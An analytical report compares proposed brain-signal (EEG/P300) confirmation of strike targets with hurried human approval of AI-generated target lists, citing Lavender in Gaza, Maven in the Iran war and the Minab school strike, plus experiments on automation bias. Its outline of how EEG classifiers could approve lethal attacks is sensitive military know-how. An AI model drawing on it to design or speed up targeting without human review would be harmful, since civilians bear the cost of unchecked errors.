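# Brain-signal confirmation of targets compared with perfunctory human approval of algorithmic target lists

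## Four ways a human can stand between an algorithm and a strike

Several armed forces now use AI decision-support systems to help find targets for attack. These systems analyse data such as drone video, satellite images or intercepted phone traffic and recommend targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. An algorithmic nomination is a person, object or place that the software proposes for a human to accept or reject. Press reports have made Israel's Lavender and the Pentagon's Maven the best-known systems. Militaries that use such software usually say that a human approves every target.

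That assurance covers very different kinds of approval. An officer may spend an hour on a nomination or click through it in seconds. In the laboratory, equipment can detect an operator's brain response to an image of a target, and lawyers and military planners have discussed systems that would treat that response itself as the approval.

### From sensor to strike

The sequence starts with sensor data. Soldiers who use small drones search video of large areas by eye. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes research that aims to speed up this search with aided target recognition, software that marks probable targets in the video. Such software typically compares parts of each image with patterns it has learned from labelled examples and gives each match a label and a score. Matches with a high enough score become nominations.

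A person then accepts or rejects each nomination. If it is accepted, the people who plan and carry out the attack choose a weapon, estimate the harm to anyone nearby, and either release the weapon or hold it back. Procedures vary, and several analysts, a legal adviser and a commander may also review the target before an attack. But if everyone later in the process relies on the first approval, the decision to attack depends mostly on that approval.

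*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025), a legal article on brain-controlled weapons, gives the definitions that writers on autonomous weapons usually use for the human's place in this sequence. A person is in the loop if they give the command to engage, on the loop if they only supervise the engagement and can intervene, and out of the loop if the engagement needs no human involvement. A veto is the power to stop an attack after a target is selected and before force is used. These terms describe a person's role but not how much thought they give the decision, so someone who studies a nomination for an hour and someone who approves it with a click after two seconds are both in the loop.

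The law of armed conflict places three duties on attackers that bear on approval, all in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under proportionality, they must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. Under the duty of precautions, they must take constant care to spare civilians and do what is feasible to verify that a target is lawful. Much of what a person needs to know to make these judgments, such as who uses a building now or what the strike would gain, does not show in a picture.

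### How a computer gets a yes or no from a brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, usually in a cap, and needs no surgery. A brain–computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into an output for a machine, as Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) explain in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Koecke separates active interfaces from reactive ones. The user of an active interface deliberately produces a signal, for example by imagining the push of a button. A reactive interface picks up the brain's response to something in the outside world, whether or not the user means to send a signal. Brain-signal confirmation of targets uses a reactive interface.

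The brain response is usually the P300, a change in the EEG roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus. It is larger for rare items that a person is looking for, so experimenters keep the matching images in the minority, a design known as the "oddball" paradigm. In *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025), 28.5 per cent of the images related to what the participant was looking for, and at least one unrelated image followed each of them.

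To collect many such responses quickly, researchers use rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), which shows images one after another in the same place, several per second. In the experiment behind *EEGFaceSem* (2026), participants watched streams of 70 images, each on screen for half a second with no pause before the next. In each stream, 20 images had the attribute participants were looking for, and they noted these matches mentally without pressing anything. Averaged over all participants, the EEG response was stronger for matching images from about 250 to 600 milliseconds after each one appeared.

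The tail of that response therefore comes after the next image appears, so the recording for one image can include brain activity from neighbouring images. Faster streams make the overlap worse. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System at about ten images a second, according to The Verge Today's *Darpa brainwave threat detection*. At that speed, three to five more images appear before a P300 does. Averages also make the method look better than it is, because they smooth out noise that is large in any single recording, and an operator scanning for threats may see each image only once.

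The step from recording to answer is the job of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. First the system cuts out the stretch of EEG that follows each image and reduces it to a list of numbers. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* used 29 electrode channels and seven time windows between 50 and 800 milliseconds, which makes 29 × 7 = 203 numbers for each image. In a typical system the operator has already sat through a calibration session with images whose content the engineers know, and from that session the program has learned a weight for each number. A simple classifier multiplies and adds:

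s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₃x₂₀₃

Here the x's are the EEG measurements, the w's are the learned weights and s is the score. The output is "target" if s exceeds a threshold and "non-target" otherwise.

A "yes" means that this stretch of EEG resembles those recorded when the same operator, or other people, looked at known targets. The system's designers choose how close the resemblance must be, and a lower threshold catches more real targets but also lets through more false ones. Seibo (2025) reports in *Brain machine hybrid model boosts acoustic target detection robustness* that researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology combined EEG with automatic sound recognition partly because brain–computer interfaces tend to produce many false alarms when used alone. The signal also varies and picks up interference, and calibration takes time.

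### One image, four set-ups

Suppose a drone photographs a flatbed truck in a farmyard. The truck is carrying long irrigation pipes, but the software nominates it as a rocket launcher.

Under **deliberate approval**, a person examines the evidence and could realistically refuse because of what it shows. An analyst enlarges the picture, looks at earlier footage to see where the truck came from, and checks whether anything besides the software's label suggests a launcher. The analyst may still get it wrong, even though the approval was deliberate.

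Under **perfunctory approval**, the person checks so little that they would have approved almost any nomination. The truck is one line in a long list, and the operator glances at the label and clicks. Speed is a symptom but not proof, since a two-second look may be enough for a tank in open desert. The test is whether the person would have responded differently to a bad nomination than to a good one. A log of the decision may not show this, because it can contain the same name, time and "approved" for the analyst who studied the truck and the operator who did not.

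In a **neural flag with review**, the operator wears an EEG cap while a stream of images flashes past, including one of the truck. The tubes catch the operator's attention, the classifier's score passes the threshold, and the system sets the image aside. The decoded brain response only selects the image for review. The operator then looks at it consciously, for as long as the procedure allows, and has the chance to see that the tubes are pipes. This review can be careful or careless, so a neural flag can end in either deliberate or perfunctory approval.

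**Neural confirmation** uses the same cap and stream of images, but the decoded response counts as the human's approval, and no conscious decision follows. Once the score for the truck passes the threshold, the attack goes ahead. The operator may realise a moment later that the tubes are pipes, but the procedure gives them no chance to stop the attack.

A neural flag and neural confirmation differ little in engineering terms. The classifier's output goes to a review screen for a neural flag, and to a weapon or the next stage of an attack for neural confirmation.

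### What militaries have built and what they have only discussed

Most of the EEG prototypes for finding targets were flagging tools. In *Leveraging Brain Computer Interaction Technologies for Military Applications*, Ries, Lance and Sajda (2011) listed uses from sorting images for analysts to marking target locations for ground troops. DARPA's threat-warning system flagged the images that had triggered a P300 and returned them to the operator to consider in full. An Army researcher told Design World that out of 1,000 images, the EEG might single out perhaps ten, which the soldier would then see again slowly.

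A prototype from the US Army Research Laboratory came closer to combining an algorithm and brain signals in one system. The commander of an armoured vehicle normally looks for threats by steering a camera. *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems* (Ries, Gibson and colleagues, 2014) describes a design in which software would pick out suspicious regions of the scene, RSVP would show only those regions to the commander, and a classifier would use the commander's EEG to identify likely targets. But in a sample scene from a video game, a standard method for finding eye-catching regions missed the armed figure, who did not stand out from the background. For their comparison tests, the researchers picked the regions by hand instead.

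EEG can also be used much earlier, before an algorithm nominates any targets. An Army account on MilitarySpot describes a plan to show images to combat-experienced soldiers and use their brain responses to label each image as threatening or not. The labelled images would then be used to train the algorithms. The soldiers' responses would therefore influence which targets the algorithms later nominate, but would not be used to approve them.

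Neural confirmation of an attack, by contrast, exists in publications. Koecke's "Mode B" is the clearest version. An unmanned ground vehicle carries a machine gun, a soldier views images of its surroundings by RSVP, and the gun fires when the interface detects the soldier's response to a target. The soldier can stop taking part at any time but cannot call off a particular shot. Koecke uses this to illustrate what engineers could conceivably build, and concludes that it would be unlawful. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, describes a looser version. It quotes J. Corde Lane, a research director at the Army laboratory, as saying that the human brain "can be part of a sensing network". The article goes beyond Lane's quote and describes how the pooled responses of a group of soldiers might be used to send a drone, call for air support or direct fire at a target.

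In *Neuro-Secure Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Samso Pericon (2026) proposes using brain data to manage an operator's workload but says that such data "should never directly authorize lethal or safety-critical action".

As of December 2026, no publicly known military system treats a brain response as approval for an attack, though classified systems may. Some accounts of military BCIs in general suggest more progress. The introduction to a 2025 post by Gielas on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross says that countries such as the United States and China are field-testing them, but the post names no trial that involves approving targets. Mantellassi and Madziwa place military neurotechnology in its "very early stages", with much of the research still in laboratories in a few countries. In *Cognitive Warfare*, the private intelligence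 firm Grey Dynamics found no public information that China fields working interfaces, despite heavy investment.

The devices that have left the laboratory do other jobs, either monitoring the wearer or steering machines. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million US Air Force study of whether headphones with electrodes can track cognitive fitness. NextGen Defense reports on a headset that recorded soldiers' brain activity during live explosive-breaching exercises to detect injury. CGTN's *Can your brain control multiple drones?* (2026) shows a university demonstration in Xi'an in which one operator controls five drones by brain signals. Israel's defence ministry is testing drone control by eye movement or brain activity, with simple commands such as left, right and forward. Alona Barnea, who heads that work, says in Ynetnews' *Flying drones with your eyes*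 that humans make the decisions and AI carries them out.

The newest experiment that bears on target decisions is *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a British study conducted with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Twenty-three participants saw a simulated landscape from a drone's viewpoint and pressed a joystick button to call each object a target or a non-target. A classifier used the EEG from just before each press to predict whether the answer would be right. In dim light, its predictions were correct 61.4 per cent of the time. The participants were right on about 78 per cent of the objects, so a program that predicted "right" every time would have scored higher. The classifier recognised fewer than half of the wrong answers. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) also had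 people answer with a button during a similar flight, but added a simulated nomination, in which the marker around each object turned red if an AI had classed it as a target and blue if it had not.

Perfunctory approval needs only a target list and someone to click through it, while neural confirmation is a proposal that could be built from existing parts. Either would allow a military to say that a human was in the loop. An operator who clicks through a list could refuse a target but hardly looks at it, whereas neural confirmation makes the operator look, if only for a fraction of a second, but leaves no time to refuse. Participants in arms-control debates call for meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for it to count as theirs. Does neural confirmation differ from perfunctory approval in any way that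 matters for that kind of control?

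## Reported cases of approval in seconds

Brain-signal confirmation of targets exists only as a proposal, so the evidence about perfunctory approval in war concerns people who worked through target lists on a screen. Much of this evidence is anonymous testimony, and most of the rest is official denials or inferences from the number of strikes.

### When an approval is perfunctory

Checking a nomination means comparing it with something else, such as recent footage or a second intelligence source. When approval is perfunctory, an operator approves unsound nominations almost as often as sound ones. An operator who barely looks, and approves 99 of every 100 sound nominations and 98 of every 100 unsound ones, adds almost nothing. If the same operator approved only 30 of every 100 unsound ones, the approval would provide real information about the target.

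Suppose an officer has watched a compound for three days and seen crews load rockets there. When the software nominates the compound, the officer approves it in three seconds. The approval is well founded despite its speed, since the officer would have refused the clinic next door just as quickly. A much slower approval can still be perfunctory, as when a reviewer in another office spends forty minutes on a nomination, entering the map grid, the weapon and the flight path, but never asks whether the building is correctly labelled.

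An approval can also be perfunctory in some respects but not others. For example, a reviewer who only checks nominated sites against a no-strike list will reject every site on the list and approve all the others.

Approval in seconds can have several causes, which need different remedies. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. Researchers have tested for it with simulated targets. Another is limited time. Wolf (2025) points out in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the same number of operators can process fewer targets if each review takes longer. A commander who fixes both the number of staff and the daily number of targets therefore caps the average review time, however sceptical the staff are.

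Superiors may also tell operators which checks to skip. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats over-reliance as mostly human error, unless standard procedures instruct operators to carry out recommendations without critical thinking. An operator who follows such an instruction is not necessarily biased. Training may reduce deference, but it cannot add hours to a shift or cancel an order. Some reformers want a minimum review time, which helps only where haste is the problem.

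### Lavender

The best-known figure, 20 seconds per target, comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. According to an account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, six Israeli intelligence officers gave testimony to Abraham, all of whom had worked with AI systems that identified suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad during the war in Gaza.

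Wolf sets out the procedure they described. Lavender analysed data on the residents of Gaza and gave most of them a rating from 1 to 100. It proposed anyone rated above a chosen threshold as an operative. An officer then checked only that the person was male before adding him to the target list. The army knew of no female operatives, so officers treated a woman's name as a software error. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a listed man reached his home, and an attack on the home followed.

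One of the six, whom the magazine calls B., described spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day. B. claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The magazine also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) thought this arguably more disturbing than the 20 seconds. Each fact makes the other worse, because a check on the target's sex can catch an error only when the software has nominated a woman. The officer would approve a male civilian wrongly listed as a fighter, even after 20 minutes spent confirming that he was a man. The approval as described was perfunctory on the question that decided whether the target was lawful, which was whether the person belonged to an armed group.

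All three causes appear in the testimony, orders most prominently. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the army gave officers "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. The testimony also shows some sign of deference. One officer said they trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, and B., in the interview that Common Dreams quotes, recalled that operators had done checks at first.

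The reported figures alone do not show that officers had no time for a longer look. Sixty targets a day at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, although the officers surely had other work and B. said that the method saved a lot of time.

The Israeli military rejected the account and, in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It said that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", and that analysts have orders to examine each target independently and verify that a strike would be lawful. In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

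Part of the military's account is compatible with the officers' testimony, because an army can require analysts to check targets and some analysts can ignore the rule. But the two sides contradict each other about the orders. The military says it required an independent examination, while the officers say that, for a time, none was required.

In December 2024 the Washington Post published its own investigation, by Elizabeth Dwoskin, which the NZ Herald also carried. The investigation described how the military used another system, Habsora or "the Gospel", to refill its bank of targets and keep up the pace of the bombing. According to The Jerusalem Post, it also found that senior officers disagreed about whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny.

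Kahn and colleagues cite that article in a footnote to support the view that the early reporting about seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. Wolf, by contrast, cites it alongside +972 Magazine as a source for the male-only check. He also says the factual basis of the magazine's report is debated, and avoids assuming that the army used the systems as described.

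Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, their explanation does not make the individual approvals more deliberate. If commanders decided that a certain rating was good enough, they made the important choice when they set that threshold, which left the officer reviewing one man's name little to decide.

None of these sources could see everything. The six officers knew what they did and what their superiors told them, but not how the rest of the army worked, and outsiders cannot test their accounts because the officers are anonymous. The military has its written orders and presumably its logs, but also an obvious interest in denying the story. The Post's informants knew about internal arguments and the growth of the target bank, but they had not timed approvals. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives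 them access to its systems. The testimony is detailed and against the speakers' own interest, so some officers probably did approve targets this way in the first months, but it is much less certain how many did or for how long.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The US case has no equivalent of B. The public knows only of a very high rate of strikes and of officials' statements that people made the decisions.

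Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use. Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack, including which munitions to use. A commander can go from identifying a target to choosing the strike package by clicking on a screen. Since late 2024, commanders have also been able to generate ranked target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, with help from Anthropic's Claude. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

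The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also stressed that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much checking went into those decisions.

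Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review target packages is "exceedingly small". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worried that approval "could end up just being a mere formality". Both critics are informed outsiders describing a risk, and neither gives a figure for review time. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, but this is delivery time and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading the information.

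Reviewers work in parallel, so the average time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps, using Maven with only 20 people, had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The strike rate on the first day in Iran, a thousand targets in 24 hours, works out to one every 86 seconds. If 20 people had done all the reviewing that day, without sleep or other duties, each target would have had about 29 minutes of one person's attention. With 200 people, it would have had nearly five hours. Planners may also have approved many of the first day's targets weeks before the war, and the calculation would not apply to those.

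The strike count is consistent with approval in seconds and with fairly long reviews. The number of nominations that reviewers refused would be more useful than the number they approved, because a list with errors and no refusals would be hard to explain unless reviewers were approving targets in seconds. None of the officials gave the number of refusals.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of that first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe this was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. The conflict research group Airwars, which spent months identifying the victims, puts the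 dead at between 157 and 168 in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Of the 157 people it identified by name, 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 26 were school staff.

The building had once been part of a military base. Klare, citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, reports that US intelligence maps did not show that it had been converted to civilian use long before. By 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story in which sources said the cause was probably an intelligence error.

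Accounts of the software's part in the strike conflict. Klare writes that the site had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but says it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed humans. In June Amnesty International USA complained that there was still no further information about any use of AI in the decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. By November O'Connor could cite several media reports, based on accounts from US officials, that mentioned outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance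 on AI.

The outdated record is the best-supported part of the account. It is still unclear whether Maven nominated the school as a target, or how long anyone spent reviewing the nomination.

Minab may not be a case of perfunctory approval. It was a status error, meaning that the target was the building the planners had in mind but its legal status was not what they thought. A conscientious reviewer who compared the nomination with the same old map would have found that the two agreed, however long the review took. A recent picture might have exposed the error if someone had checked it to see how the building was being used. The Truth International describes bright blue and pink paint on the school, and sports fields beside it.

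Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that simply copies what militaries already do can speed up that kind of error. On this view, software that works correctly can still make an old record more dangerous, because a commander receives the record sooner and in a cleaner form.

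The official investigation might settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released it. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site, according to a reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the formal inquiry would interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* later cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

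In October, Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Jason Crow, a member of Congress, wrote to the defence secretary asking for a release date. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

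### Maven's first years

The Pentagon had used Maven's algorithms for years before the war on Iran. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars with The Intercept, retells the event from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and earlier reporting by NPR. Two of the three men in the vehicle died. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm, and told NPR that they were friends driving home after a day's work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had found something that people had overlooked, as its designers intended, but the commander still had to judge who was in the vehicle because detecting it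 did not establish that.

Shabibi writes mainly about Somalia, where US special forces at Baledogle airbase received Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Comparing civilian harm before and after that date, Shabibi reports that it increased after Maven's introduction and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. This counts against the hope that better detection would by itself spare civilians.

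It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the harm. The Pentagon still keeps secret which strikes the algorithms aided, so nobody outside can compare those strikes with the rest. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and looser rules could raise civilian deaths with or without an algorithm. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) had the same problem when they reviewed American, Ukrainian and Israeli systems in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. They found that it is difficult to identify what part the software played in any particular attack without privileged access.

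## Whether operators defer to algorithmic targets in experiments

Researchers running an experiment choose which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how often people follow the wrong ones. Outsiders cannot do this for the nominations that officers approved in Gaza or Iran, because they do not know which were unsound. Several recent experiments used soldiers or officer cadets, and most found less deference to AI than the testimony about Lavender suggests. But the experimental conditions probably made deference less likely than it is in a real approval queue.

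### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving the farmyard truck as a rocket launcher because the software labels it as one. If the software misses a real launcher in the next field, and the analyst misses it too because no alert appeared, that is an error of omission. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the bias in the 1990s, in research on how pilots use automated cockpit aids.

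Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice that a person would do better to follow. An averse analyst might dismiss a target that the algorithm has correctly labeled as a launcher, and so let it fire. Aversion can also lead to civilian deaths if the analyst dismisses a warning that the target is civilian.

Accidents with two US air-defence systems are the usual military examples. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify them automatically. In their most automatic modes, they also fire unless a person intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used these very similar systems.

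During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and operators confirmed attacks on tracks that the software had wrongly identified. The Army had encouraged these errors of commission through guidance that made automatic engagement the default and training that consisted largely of rote drills.

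The Navy favoured human decisions and taught its crews that parts of Aegis could fail. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

It is less clear that the crew distrusted the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise what Aegis was showing. In a later study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected its output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and people under that much stress can misread a display they trust.

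### Identifying aircraft at West Point

The accidents show that both failures happen, but not how often. Kahn and colleagues tried to measure them in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly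 varied whether the advice was right. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which participants switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
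| Predicted rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which participants did not switch and the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The two rates for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is a share of all 516 rounds in which cadets received AI advice, though the AI was wrong in only about half of them. The 8.3 per cent comes from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice. The higher figures, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, are therefore better estimates of how often a reviewer accepts a bad nomination.

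Even these figures may be too low. Judging by the totals, the researchers seem to have also counted rounds in which a participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. These participants had no reason to switch, so they appear in the results as having rejected bad advice. Among people who started with the right answer, the share who gave it up would be higher.

The 45 per cent figure for "algorithm aversion" has a similar problem, because it doesn't show that people turned down good advice almost half the time. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the 229 in which they didn't switch answers make up nearly nine in ten. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, so in most of those rounds their first answer was probably already right and matched the AI's. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence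 in one's own answer.

The difference between cadets and the public is more solid, and it remained after controlling for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. But its cause is uncertain. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what they would get by guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets also answered three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and they all came from one institution. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it.

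Cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm, so they did not seem to defer to the AI because it was a machine. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, since a tested system normally deserves more of it. But the "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets were responding to a reassurance unrelated to the quality of the advice. A military could reassure its officers about a targeting system in the same way.

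The 702 members of the public came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The results roughly matched their prediction that reliance on AI would rise and then level off as people learned more about it. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. If the pattern also holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to a targeting system could make them more deferential than no introduction.

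### Approving strikes and shooting

Identifying an aircraft in a survey is very different from approving an attack. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to a real targeting decision. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

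Yahli Shereshevsky, a co-author and law lecturer at the University of Haifa, had already described the results in May in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

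Shereshevsky uses the result against legal scholars who assume that human approval of AI targets will become a rubber stamp. Kahn and colleagues list *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) among the works warning that operators could become passive recipients of an algorithm's output. The experiment weakens one argument for that view. If soldiers trusted software simply because it seems objective, the Israeli participants should have approved more strikes when software recommended them, but they approved fewer.

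But officers can prefer human intelligence and still give perfunctory approval. Suppose they approve 97 of every 100 strikes that human analysts propose and 90 of every 100 that software proposes. They would be averse to the algorithm but still approve nearly everything it proposed. Their refusals would also help only if most of the nominations they refused were unsound.

Factors that had little to do with the evidence about a target also influenced approval in the experiments. According to a reader's summary of the paper in a comment on Schneier's post, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Another commenter wondered whether soldiers behave differently when they know that researchers are watching, which is a fair question because the officers who described 20-second approvals served in the same armed forces as the participants.

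Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested the decision to shoot in an Australian experiment, which they describe in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In 2024 they showed 81 officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching or walking past friendly soldiers. The stranger might carry a rifle, for instance, or only a camera. The cadets controlled a crosshair with a mouse, as if operating a remote weapon, and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software, and others had no labels.

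Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In one of the two series of films, cadets made far more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera rather than a rifle, so they often shot someone who posed no threat. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, cadets decided correctly in about 93 per cent of the clearer films with a rifle and only 29 per cent of those with a camera. Correct labels could have prevented some of those mistakes, but the researchers detected no benefit.

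Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes. They also note that their advance warning that the labels could be wrong may have led some participants to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Other research on military and intelligence personnel also finds scepticism, although it doesn't involve approving targets. In a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) reports that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. In the survey behind the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, US officers rated hypothetical military technologies and doubted the merits of working with AI. The survey measured how much officers said they would trust a machine, but an officer who distrusts the software may still approve its targets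 if a superior expects it.

### How an approval queue differs

The West Point participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so following the AI took the extra effort of changing that answer. In a typical approval queue, following the software is usually the easiest option. Its label comes first, the reviewer may never form a separate opinion, and accepting the nomination takes one click. Refusing may take more work, because the reviewer has to find a reason and perhaps explain it to someone.

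The AI adviser in the West Point experiment was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has checked fifty correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one. A targeting system that is wrong once in ten nominations, the rate reported for Lavender, gives reviewers more reason to relax than the adviser in the experiment did. Reviewers are then more likely to miss each error, even if there are fewer errors in total.

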